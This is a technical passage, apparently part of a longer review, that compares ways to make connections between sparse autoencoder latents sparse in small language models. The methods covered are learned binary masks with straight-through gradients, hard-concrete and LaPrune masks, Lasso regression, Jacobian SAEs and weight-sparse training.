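4. Apply the decoders to get a reconstruction of every attention and MLP output.

For a downstream dictionary $d$, leaving out the attention factors, step 3 is

$$\tilde F^{d} = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_u \left(M^{ud} \odot V^{ud}\right)\tilde F^{u} + W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,x_0 + c^d\right)$$

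where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and the tilde marks activations from this mode. Drori calls the result almost a standalone model, since it takes only the attention patterns and the scales from the original.

Errors build up from layer to layer, even if every switch is on. The first layer's reconstructions are slightly wrong, so the second layer receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own errors. TopK can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose two latents with preactivations of 1.02 and 1.00 compete for the last active place. An error of only 0.03 can swap them, and then every latent connected to the first one loses a contribution based on its full value of 1.02.

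The layer-by-layer order also limits the choice of activation function. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the latents of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall, so some layers can have more active latents than others. Drori's sparse pass could not use this rule directly, because a layer's preactivations depend on which earlier latents are active, and the pooled rule selects those latents only after every layer's preactivations are known.

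### A gradient for an on-off switch

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A switch that is either zero or one doesn't change slightly, so Drori puts a continuous parameter $L_{ij}$ behind each one:

$$M_{\text{soft}} = \text{sigmoid}(L), \qquad M = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{\text{soft}} > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so a connection is on exactly when its $L_{ij}$ is positive. The matrix that enters the forward pass is

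$$\hat M = (M - M_{\text{soft}}).\text{detach}() + M_{\text{soft}}$$

The detach instruction makes the software treat the expression in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. Numerically the two soft terms cancel and $\hat M$ equals $M$, so the forward pass uses only zeros and ones. In the backward pass the bracket has no derivative, and what remains is the derivative of the sigmoid:

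$$\frac{\partial \hat M_{ij}}{\partial L_{ij}} = s(1-s), \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}(L_{ij})$$

This trick is called a straight-through estimator because the gradient passes through the threshold as if it were not there. The true derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applies a sigmoid-based estimator of the same family to the latents themselves, to train an SAE whose activations are all zero or one.

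To find when a switch turns off, let $h_i$ be the preactivation of downstream latent $i$ and let $\ell$ be all the loss terms apart from the mask penalty. The switch multiplies the contribution $V_{ij}\tilde F_j$, so the chain rule gives

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat M_{ij}} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,V_{ij}\,\tilde F_j$$

The mask penalty is an L1 penalty, and for a mask of zeros and ones the L1 norm is simply the number of connections. If each connection costs $\alpha$, the full gradient is

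$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial L_{ij}} = s(1-s)\left(G_{ij} + \alpha\right)$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is always positive, so it affects only how fast $L_{ij}$ moves, while the sign of the bracket determines the direction. If a stronger connection would reduce the loss at a rate greater than $\alpha$, $L_{ij}$ rises. Otherwise it falls, and the connection disappears once $L_{ij}$ drops below zero.

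In the earlier example with upstream latents P, Q and R, R contributes −0.8 to a preactivation whose true value is 2.1. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from 2.1 and everything except R's switch is fixed. Without R, the preactivation is 3.0 and the loss is 0.81. With R, the preactivation is 2.2 and the loss is 0.01. R therefore reduces the loss by 0.80, and an ideal procedure would keep it whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.80.

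The straight-through gradient gives a different rule. The gradient is $G = 2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.8) = -0.16$ with R on and $G = 2 \times 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -1.44$ with R off.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | $G+\alpha$ with R on | $G+\alpha$ with R off | What happens to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −1.34 | Stays on |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.94 | Alternates, off about a quarter of the time |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | −0.44 | Alternates, off about two thirds of the time |
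| 2.0 | 1.84 | 0.56 | Turns off for good |

In the last row, starting from $L = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the switch turns off after about 24 steps. In the middle rows, it alternates between on and off. While R is on, almost no error is left for it to correct, so the gradient for keeping it on is small and the penalty outweighs it. Once R is off, the error returns and the gradient overstates the benefit of turning it on. The estimator measures the effect of changing a switch slightly rather than flipping it, and with a squared loss the two effects differ by the square of the connection's contribution, here 0.64. Strong connections can therefore alternate over a wider range of penalties than weak ones.

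In real training, the dictionaries adjust along with the switches and the learning rate may fall, so many switches probably settle. Those near the threshold could still end up on or off by chance. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which learned masks over the nodes of a vision transformer, found that two identical runs on a GPU differed in about 3% of mask decisions. Connection masks may be more or less stable. Repeating Drori's experiment with the same settings would show how much of a graph is reproducible.

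The slope $s(1-s)$ can also keep a switch from changing. It is 0.25 at the threshold but only 0.0066 at $L=-5$, so a connection that has been off long enough to reach $L=-5$ returns about 38 times more slowly under plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps, reduce the problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* clamps its mask parameters between −1 and 1 after every step, which keeps the slope above 0.19.

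The penalty puts rare latents at a disadvantage. If R is active on only one token in 250, its average $G$ is 250 times smaller, but the penalty stays the same. A penalty of 0.01 would then be enough to remove R permanently. That is reasonable if the aim is to minimise average error, but it can mean removing a connection that matters a great deal in a few contexts and keeping one that matters slightly in many.

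Inhibitory connections pose a separate problem because gradients pass through TopK only for the latents it keeps. If an inhibitory connection keeps its target inactive, a loss computed from the active latents gives the connection no gradient, and only the penalty acts on it. The penalty pushes the connection towards off until the target starts to fire where it shouldn't, and the gradient then turns the connection on again. A loss that compared preactivations would avoid this.

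### The four losses

Each training step runs both passes and adds up four terms:

$$\mathcal L = \alpha_{\text{recons}}\mathcal L_{\text{recons}} + \tilde\alpha_{\text{recons}}\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_{\text{faithful}}\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_{\text{mask}}\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}$$

The settings that Drori lists imply the following weights.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | What it is there to prevent |
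|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla reconstruction | Error of the vanilla pass against the true outputs | 1 | Later dictionaries learning from corrupted inputs |
| Sparse reconstruction | Error of the sparsely-connected pass against the true outputs | 1 | A sparse graph that does not reproduce the model |
| Faithfulness | Distance of the sparsely-connected pass from the vanilla pass | 0.2 | Accurate outputs computed in a different way |
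| Mask penalty | Number of connections | 0 to 0.01 | A dense graph |

He trained on 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and repeated the run with six mask penalties: 0, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.01. The mask can remove connections even at a penalty of zero, because the other terms turn off any switch whose contribution increases the error.

The task obviously requires the sparse reconstruction term and the mask penalty, but Drori gives two reasons not to train on those alone. One is stability. Early in training the first dictionaries are poor, their errors compound through six layers, and the last dictionaries receive inputs that bear little relation to the real activations. The vanilla term avoids this by giving every dictionary a clean input to learn from.

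His other reason is that the sparse pass is effectively a new network, several layers deep, and could learn to reproduce the original's activations through a different mechanism. In the vanilla pass, each dictionary has one hidden layer and takes its input directly from the original, so it is less able to do this. The faithfulness term keeps the sparse pass close to the vanilla pass. For example, if the vanilla latent for "university" is active on a token, the sparse pass should activate that latent too, rather than reach a similar reconstruction through a latent for "faculty".

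This argument depends on the quality of the vanilla pass, which there is now some reason to doubt. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of Boolean logic in which the true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could rewrite a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the outputs but lost the intermediate steps. A CLT can do this because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later layer, bypassing the computation between them.

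A penalty on connections may encourage such shortcuts. The mask covers connections between latents but not a latent's writes to MLP outputs. A first-layer latent has no upstream connections, and in Pythia-70m it can write to all six MLP outputs. Replacing a chain of latents with first-layer latents would therefore lower the mask penalty, and the faithfulness term would not penalize this if the vanilla pass had taken the same shortcut. It is unknown whether this happens in practice. Drori did not report runs that leave out one loss at a time, so the roles in the table rest on his reasoning rather than a comparison.

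### The memory cost

A mask has as many entries as the virtual weight matrix it covers, about 16.8 million for each pair of dictionaries. In Pythia, attention and MLP run side by side, so each dictionary has two upstream dictionaries for every earlier layer. The number of pairs in a six-layer model is

$$2 \times 2 \times (1+2+3+4+5) = 60$$

which gives about 1.0 billion switches. In a transformer where the MLP comes after attention, each layer's attention SAE would also be upstream of its CLT. That makes 66 pairs and 1.1 billion switches.

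For comparison, Pythia-70m has about 70 million parameters, and the matrices of all twelve dictionaries together have about 82 million. At four bytes per number, the mask parameters take 4 GB. Training with Adam also needs a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to 16 GB. The virtual weights take even more memory because those that lead to an attention latent have a separate value for each of the eight heads. With these included, the virtual weights fill 270 matrices with 4.5 billion entries in total.

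The number of switches grows with the square of the dictionary width and the square of the number of layers. A 24-layer model with 32,768 latents per dictionary, which is not large by current standards, would have 1,104 pairs and about 1.2 trillion switches. The current method is therefore limited to very small models. Drori proposes several remedies but has not reported results for any of them.

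One would first train without a mask and record which latents are active together. One would then use these statistics to shortlist about 1,000 connections for each latent, and only those connections would have switches. For Pythia-70m this leaves about 41 million switches, roughly 25 times fewer than without the shortlist, and the number grows in proportion to width and depth rather than to their squares.

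The shortlist would miss many inhibitory connections, for the same reason that TWERA handles them badly, and Drori presents the ability to keep these connections as one of the advantages of a learned mask. One could also shortlist pairs that are never active together, but most of these are unrelated. The latents also keep changing after the selection, and a connection that becomes useful later could not be added to the shortlist.

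The backward pass needs the virtual weights to compute gradients for upstream activations. Treating those activations as constants cuts the gradient between layers, so the software can handle one pair at a time instead of keeping the virtual weights for all 60 pairs at once. The drawback is that an upstream latent gets no gradient from its activation's effect on later latents. Its decoder vector can still adapt to them, because that vector is part of the virtual weight, but the latent would no longer learn from the sparse pass when to fire.

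**Computing only the weights in use.** In a comment on his own post, Drori points out that most virtual weights have no effect on any given token. With $K$ active latents in each dictionary, only the $K^2$ weights between active latents matter, and for $K=16$ that is 256 instead of 16.8 million. But to compute only those weights, the sparse pass would have to get the list of active downstream latents from the vanilla pass. It would then no longer be a model that runs by itself, and it could not activate the wrong latent, which is one of the errors we would like to measure.

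His compromise is to take the $100K$ latents with the largest vanilla preactivations, compute their preactivations in the sparse pass, and let TopK choose among them. For a batch of $B$ tokens this needs $100BK^2$ virtual weights, or 25,600 per token with $K=16$. If one stores the weights separately for each token, a batch of more than about 655 tokens would need more memory than the full matrix at the width of his experiment. For dictionaries with 32,768 latents, the break-even point is about 42,000 tokens. The compromise is therefore useful for wide dictionaries, but it reduces only the number of virtual weights. The switches would still need a billion entries of their own unless one combined the compromise with a shortlist.

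### Other masks

Leaving the mask soft avoids the need for a straight-through estimator. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives every SAE latent a weight between zero and one, and trains the weights to minimise the error in reproducing the output of a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations), plus 0.01 times the sum of the weights. The weights all start at 0.5, and after 400 steps the paper ranks the latents by weight. This procedure doesn't force any weight to be exactly zero.

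A soft mask works there because the SAE and the probe are fixed. Drori trains his dictionaries along with the mask, so a soft mask would allow the penalty to fall without any connections being removed. Multiplying every soft switch by 0.1 and every virtual weight by 10 would leave the computation unchanged but cut the penalty by 90%. Binary switches prevent this because rescaling the weights can't make up for a switch that is off.

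A hard-concrete mask lies between the two. Louizos and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used it to choose the edges between attention heads and MLPs that matter for a particular task. Each edge has a learnable parameter $\phi$, and training draws a random mask value from it:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \phi}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1\right)\right)$$

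Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the values of $s$ cluster near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between 0 and 1, so $z$ can be exactly zero or one. With $\phi = 0$ and the common choice $\beta = 2/3$, about 17% of draws are zero, 17% are one and the rest lie in between. The probability that an edge is nonzero is a smooth function of $\phi$, so the expected number of edges has an ordinary gradient.

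The drawback is that the model trains on a random, partly fractional mask. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore have to apply a threshold, such as 0.5, after training, and the resulting circuit differs slightly from the one they trained. Drori uses a binary mask in every forward pass, so the circuit stays the same when training stops, but his gradients are wrong in the way the example with R shows.

Two other choices in Edge Pruning would carry over to connections between latents. Instead of a fixed penalty, it has a target sparsity $t$ and adds to the loss

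$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

where $s$ is now the current sparsity. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are trained in the opposite direction, to increase the loss, so the pressure grows for as long as the target is out of reach. The target itself rises gradually from zero. Runs usually end slightly short of it, but one can ask for a level of sparsity directly, whereas Drori has to try several penalties and see how many connections each one leaves.

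Bhaskar and colleagues also found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. They added a mask on each node, which removes all its outgoing edges at once. For Drori's twelve dictionaries this would take only 49,152 extra switches. A node mask of this kind would also limit how many latents have any outgoing connections, which his penalty does only indirectly. (Gao and colleagues and *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* use masks on nodes alone to isolate the circuit for one task.)

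Scale is the main obstacle to applying Edge Pruning directly to a graph like Drori's. Edge Pruning worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters but only 3.88 million edges at the level of attention heads and MLPs. Drori's graph has about 260 times as many edges, even though its model is nearly 200 times smaller.

Newer operators fix the number of connections exactly. Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *LaPrune*, take $n$ scores $r_i$ and a budget $k$, and compute a soft mask

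$$p_i = \sigma\left(\frac{r_i - b}{t}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function similar to the sigmoid. The layer solves for the barrier $b$ and the temperature $t$ so that two conditions hold:

$$\sum_i p_i = k, \qquad \sum_i p_i^2 = \left[a + (1-a)\gamma\right]k, \qquad a = \frac{k}{n}$$

The first condition fixes the mask's total, and the second uses a hardness parameter $\gamma$ to set how close the mask is to binary. At $\gamma = 0$ all the entries are equal, and at $\gamma = 1$ the mask is a top-$k$ selection. Training can begin with a soft mask, so that every candidate gets some gradient, and then harden it without changing the total.

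In a test with 200 input features, ten of which were informative, gradual hardening identified the informative ones with an F1 score (which combines missed and wrongly chosen features) of 0.855, compared with 0.375 for a hard top-$k$ with a straight-through gradient. When Antczak and colleagues trained SAEs on an image model's activations, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.346 with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.9. The straight-through version left 1.155 unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. These results count against using straight-through gradients with a hard top-$k$, but Drori uses them differently. He compares each switch with a fixed threshold and lets a penalty determine how many stay on, so his switches do not compete for a fixed number of places.

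An exact budget for connections would set $C$ in advance instead of leaving it to be determined by training. A budget per latent would give every latent the same number of connections, even those that need only three. A budget shared across a pair of dictionaries would let the number vary between latents, but it would fix only the mean number per latent, not the median.

LaPrune would probably be fast enough. On one A100 GPU, the forward and backward passes for ten million scores take about 11 milliseconds and 305 MB of memory. At that rate, a billion switches would add about a second to every training step.

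The soft mask is a bigger concern. Suppose a third-layer latent is allowed 100 of 16,384 possible connections. By Antczak and colleagues' approximation, about 1% of the mask entries lie measurably between zero and one at $\gamma = 0.9$. That is roughly 165 partial connections, more than the 100 allowed, and the final step to a binary mask would change all of them. Raising $\gamma$ further during training is risky, because accuracy fell to 1% at $\gamma = 0.9$ in one of their image classification tests. Nobody seems to have tried the operator on connections between latents.

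### Connections without a mask

In 2023, researchers tried a simpler way to learn sparse connections, also on a small Pythia model. They kept the SAEs before and after an MLP fixed and fit a matrix $W$ so that $W$ times the input latents approximated the output latents, with an L1 penalty on the entries of $W$. One output latent was approximately 0.26 times a latent for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". In most layers, a linear map predicted over 95% of the latents nearly as well as a small neural network, though the cutoff for "nearly" was arbitrary. However, the coefficients describe correlations, and because the SAEs were fixed, training could not change the latents to depend on fewer inputs.

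Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, extend much the same idea across layers. Their method, CircuitLasso, collects the latent activations $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ at an earlier and a later point of the network and solves

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \left\|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\right\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

This is a standard sparse regression, or Lasso. It is convex, so it has no poor local solutions, and it needs no gradients through the language model. Yin and colleagues criticise learned masks because they are non-convex and need one parameter for every candidate edge. The second objection also applies to their matrix $A$, which has one entry per pair of latents. In practice, though, the regression splits into separate problems, one per downstream latent, so the whole matrix never has to be in memory at once.

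On small transformers with known circuits, with components rather than latents as the units, CircuitLasso made about as many mistakes as a leading gradient-based method (an average of 3.16 wrong edges, compared with 2.98) in a third of the time. Four fifths of CircuitLasso's mistakes were missed edges.

Regression can mislead when applied to SAE latents. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a late latent for words ending in "-self" to an earlier one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two latents often occur together in the sentences they used. A mask over virtual weights is less prone to this error because each connection's coefficient comes from the decoder and encoder vectors, whereas regression fits it freely to the data. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that masking optimises faithfulness directly, which CircuitLasso does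 not, and they have not compared the two methods experimentally.

Another successor, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), keeps the joint training but drops the mask. It trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next. First, every layer's dictionary learns to predict the next layer's activations with 64 active latents. Training then lowers the number to 32 and works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, the dictionary's prediction passes through the next layer's frozen encoder and TopK, and the loss is the squared difference between the resulting latents and the next layer's actual active latents.

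The effect is measured by taking the virtual weights from each latent to the next layer and computing the five largest weights' share of the total size. In GPT-2 small the share was 50%, compared with 32% for a CLT and 21% for ordinary SAEs. A control with the same schedule but the original dense target had a much lower share, so the gain comes from predicting latents and not from the extra training. The method takes about one and a half times as long as training an SAE and doesn't require storing a billion-entry mask.

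The result is concentrated but not sparse, since half of the total weight still goes to the other 12,283 latents in the next layer, and anyone who wants a graph has to choose a cutoff. The measure also relies on the size of virtual weights, which is a poor guide to their importance, and it counts outgoing connections, whereas $C$ counts incoming ones. Kaneko and colleagues note that the measure partly overlaps with what they train for, so they rely more on experiments that change or remove latents. Their work does suggest that some of the density in ordinary dictionaries comes from the training objective, and that one can reduce it without deciding on every connection separately.

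*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorises a trained model's weight matrices into simple components, each with one sparse vector for its input and one for its output, instead of using a dictionary of activations. Because the components' own weights are sparse, there is no separate table of connections to learn.

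## Sparsifying by a penalty on derivatives or by zeroing weights

A learned mask needs one switch for every pair of latents, about a billion of them for Pythia-70m. Two other methods get sparse connections without a mask. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave the original network unchanged and penalise the derivatives between two SAEs, which makes the SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. Weight-sparse training produces a new network in which nearly all weights are zero. This involves no reconstruction, but the network predicts text less well than a dense one of the same size and takes far more compute to train.

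### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. To get from the input latents to the output latents, one decodes the input latents, runs the MLP on the result, and encodes the MLP's output. The derivative $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ rises as input latent $j$ rises while the other input latents stay the same. The matrix of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian, and the training loss includes a penalty on its entries:

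$$\mathcal L = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_i\sum_j |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the SAEs' ordinary reconstruction errors. The last term is $\lambda$ times the average size of the $k^2$ derivatives that can be nonzero on a token. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is a pair of ordinary SAEs.

An absolute-value penalty pushes a derivative of 0.001 toward zero as strongly as one of 0.4. Weak dependences that contribute little to the reconstruction therefore tend to go to zero, while strong and useful ones remain. A squared penalty would mostly shrink the large derivatives and barely affect the small ones.

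In an early version of Farnik and colleagues' method, the MLP received the input SAE's reconstruction, and the output SAE was trained on the MLP's resulting output. Each change to the input SAE therefore changed the output SAE's training data, which made training unstable. To avoid this, they now give the MLP its true input during training. Drori added his vanilla pass for much the same reason.

### From a trillion derivatives to a thousand

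SAEs for a model with about 1,000 dimensions can easily have 32,000 latents each. The Jacobian for one token then has about a billion entries, and the Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens have about a trillion in total, far too many to compute at every training step.

Almost all of these derivatives are zero, however. If an output latent is not among the $k$ largest, a small change in the input leaves it at zero, so its derivatives are zero. On the input side, Farnik and colleagues apply TopK to the latents a second time before decoding them. This doesn't change any values, since only $k$ latents are nonzero, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent zero. This is reasonable because the SAE could never produce an input with $k+1$ active latents. This leaves a block of $k \times k$ derivatives, or 1,024 for $k=32$.

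Standard software would need $k$ backward passes to compute this block. A formula derived by hand needs only three matrix multiplications:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \left(W_{\text{enc}}^{y}\,W_2\right)\,\text{diag}\left(\phi'(z)\right)\,\left(W_1\,W_{\text{dec}}^{x}\right)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights, $z$ contains the inputs to its hidden neurons, and $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function. The encoder matrix of the output SAE and the decoder matrix of the input SAE include only the active latents. The right-hand product gives how much each input latent changes the input to each hidden neuron, the middle factor gives how strongly each neuron responds to that change, and the left-hand product gives how much each neuron changes each output latent.

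Suppose an invented MLP has two hidden neurons. Raising an input latent by 1 raises the first neuron's input by 2 and lowers the second's by 1. Raising the first neuron's output by 1 raises the output latent by 0.5, and raising the second's by 1 raises it by 1. The derivative is then

$$2 \times 0.5 \times \phi'(z_1) - 1 \times 1 \times \phi'(z_2) = \phi'(z_1) - \phi'(z_2)$$

On a token where the first neuron is strongly on and the second is off, the slopes are about 1 and 0, so the derivative is about 1. On a token where both neurons are strongly on, the derivative is about 0. The same two latents can therefore be strongly connected on one token and almost unconnected on another. If the slopes were always 1, the formula would give an ordinary virtual weight, which is the same for every token.

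The Jacobian penalty adds about 9% to training time on Pythia-70m, with 100 million training tokens and one consumer graphics card. A pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train, while a single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take 66.

### Sparser derivatives or only smaller ones?

Farnik and colleagues report the share of the $k^2$ derivatives above a threshold such as 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens. They can't count exact zeros because nothing sets derivatives to zero the way TopK does for latents. Each derivative is a sum over all the MLP's hidden neurons (2,048 per layer in Pythia-70m), and it is zero only if the terms cancel exactly. Adjusting an output latent's encoder vector to make one derivative zero would also change that latent's derivatives with respect to every other input latent.

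A fixed threshold makes it hard to compare models. For the median pair of latents, the average size of the derivative was 0.0087 in layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 0.0045 in layer 7 of Pythia-160m and 0.0007 in layer 15 of Pythia-410m. A threshold of 0.01 is only slightly above the median in the smallest model but about 14 times the median in the largest. Pythia-410m could therefore look much sparser than Pythia-70m just because its derivatives are smaller.

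The same problem could arise within one model. A penalty on the size of derivatives might simply make all of them smaller, and then fewer would exceed the threshold even though the pattern of connections had not changed. Invented numbers for ten derivatives show how to distinguish the two cases:

| Change | Derivatives | Share above 0.01 | Sum of sizes | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One of 0.4, nine of 0.05 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.4 |
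| All shrink tenfold | One of 0.04, nine of 0.005 | 10% | 0.085 | 0.04 |
| Only the small ones shrink tenfold | One of 0.4, nine of 0.005 | 10% | 0.445 | 0.4 |

The threshold measure gives 10% in both of the last two rows, but the pattern has become sparser only in the last row. The largest derivative distinguishes the two cases. More generally, one can compute the $L_p$ norm by raising each derivative's size to the power $p$, adding up the results and taking the $p$-th root. The norm depends more on the largest entries as $p$ increases. If all the derivatives shrink by the same factor, so does every norm. If only the small ones shrink, $L_1$ falls and the norms with high $p$ hardly change.

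In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms fell while $L_4$ and higher norms stayed roughly the same. The derivatives got slightly smaller overall, but most of the effect was sparsification.

After each training step, the code rescales every decoder vector to length one, which probably helps. Otherwise the input SAE could multiply its latents by ten and divide its decoder vectors by ten, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut every derivative by 90%. Drori's binary switches prevent a similar trick with the mask penalty.

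### The strength of the penalty

With a small $\lambda$, the SAEs perform like ordinary ones. As $\lambda$ grows, the derivatives become sparser, but the SAEs explain less of the activations' variance and preserve less of the model's ability to predict text. Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with many values of $\lambda$ and looked for a point where the Jacobian was already much sparser but the predictions were only slightly worse. They found it at about $\lambda = 0.5$ for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and about $\lambda = 1$ for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. In Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, every quality measure got worse when $\lambda$ rose above 1. With the same $\lambda$ in all layers, the middle layers generally did worse than the early and late ones, so the best value may differ between layers.

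Nearly all the damage occurred in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work. It may be that training lowers the penalty by shortening the output SAE's encoder vectors. The formula for the Jacobian contains these vectors and the input SAE's decoder vectors, but only the decoder vectors have a fixed length. With shorter encoder vectors, the output latents would then be too small to reconstruct the MLP's output properly. This would also explain why the derivatives shrank slightly.

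The trade-off curve for predictions averages the two SAEs' scores, so it doesn't show how uneven the damage is. If the input SAE's score barely changes, a two-point drop in the average means the output SAE's score fell by nearly four points.

The reconstruction error in this sweep measures how much the two SAEs lose by adapting to the penalty. It doesn't include the loss from removing the connections below the threshold, because the output SAE encodes the MLP's true output, which the MLP computes from its full input, including everything that passes through the small derivatives. Drori's sparsely-connected pass does include that loss, because a latent there gets nothing through a connection that is off. A Jacobian SAE and a masked dictionary with the same reconstruction error are therefore not equally good.

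### When a derivative misleads

In the test that lowered input latents by a full unit, the derivative predicted the effect for 97.7% of pairs. Farnik and colleagues also varied one input latent at a time, from zero to at least five, and recorded how the output latent responded. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, for which the derivative at one point gives the effect of a change of any size. Another 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape. The share of straight lines was higher with the penalty than without it.

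In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, however, 2.1% of pairs had a derivative near zero even though lowering the input latent changed the output latent considerably. The output latent in these pairs was usually close to the point where it switches off. With 1,024 pairs per token, 2.1% is about 22 pairs. If 50 derivatives on a token exceed the threshold, a graph of those 50 connections would leave out about 22 others that also matter. Many of these probably come from the competition for the $k$ active places, which a mask over virtual weights doesn't count either.

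Both tests also cover only pairs where both latents are active. When an input latent keeps an output latent switched off, the derivative is exactly zero, so neither the penalty nor the sparsity measure includes this effect.

Even when an output latent responds linearly to an input latent on one token, the derivative can differ on the next token, because it depends on which hidden neurons are active. This variation seems to be moderate. For typical pairs, the derivative's standard deviation across tokens was about a quarter of its average size in Pythia-70m and nearly 40% in Pythia-410m. These figures are rough, since the two latents in the median Pythia-70m pair were active together on only three tokens of the sample. Some pairs are easy to interpret. For example, one of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m joins an input latent and an output latent that both respond to the first part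 of a negative contraction, such as "didn" or "couldn".

### One MLP at a time

The hand-derived formula makes the method fast, but it assumes a GPT-2-style MLP. Most newer language models have gated MLPs, in which one set of hidden values multiplies another. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending the method to gated MLPs would be fairly easy.

Layer normalisation is harder to include because it rescales each entry of a vector by an amount that depends on all the others, which adds a large intermediate term to the calculation. To compute the derivatives across an MLP together with its normalisation and skip connection, Fillingham and colleagues replaced the normalisation in their toy model with a function that acts on each entry separately. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which also contain attention.

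Attention also increases the number of derivatives, because an output latent can depend on the active latents at every earlier token. With $k=32$ and 1,000 tokens of context, there are about a million derivatives per token instead of 1,024. So although the penalty adds little compute for a single MLP, it would add much more for a graph of the whole network.

### Training with mostly zero weights

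Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers by enforcing sparsity on the network itself. After each update by AdamW, a standard optimiser, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The limit also applies to embeddings and biases.

A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes a gradient for it. But it starts from zero at every step, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept. This may make it hard to find better connections late in training. Gao and colleagues think their method does not explore the possible sets of connections as efficiently as it could.

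It helps to start with a dense network, so that early training can identify useful weights before most weights are set to zero. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily from all of them to the target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate has to rise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this factor is about 32 times its starting value. Without this adjustment, reducing the number of weights gradually brought no benefit.

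Keeping the largest weights also worked better than learning which to keep. Gao and colleagues tried the hard-concrete mask of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task, and the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, the mask often turned off all the weights, so they had to set a floor on the penalty.

At most places in the network, no more than a quarter of the activations can be nonzero. Query and key channels are nodes in the graph, so it can describe why an attention head attends where it does, which Drori's graph cannot. One part of the network is dense, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't need to store common word pairs. The table is simple to interpret, but the sparse count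 leaves out its direct connections. Drori's dense input from the token embedding is a similar exception.

Drori later trained such networks on short stories. The table below lists the sizes of the four two-layer models in his *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). The last column is the width of the residual stream multiplied by the share of nonzero weights.

| Width | Share of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights | Average inputs per MLP neuron |
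|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million | 128 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 16 |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 15 |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 8 |

These averages are not comparable with $C$, which counts dependences between latents directly, with the residual stream already multiplied out. Here an input is a channel of the residual stream, and many earlier neurons can write to the same channel. In the widest model, whose MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, about 33 neurons of the first MLP write to each channel. A second-layer neuron with eight inputs could therefore depend on up to about 270 first-layer neurons, and $C$ would count each of those dependences as a connection.

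### Nonzero weights and total width

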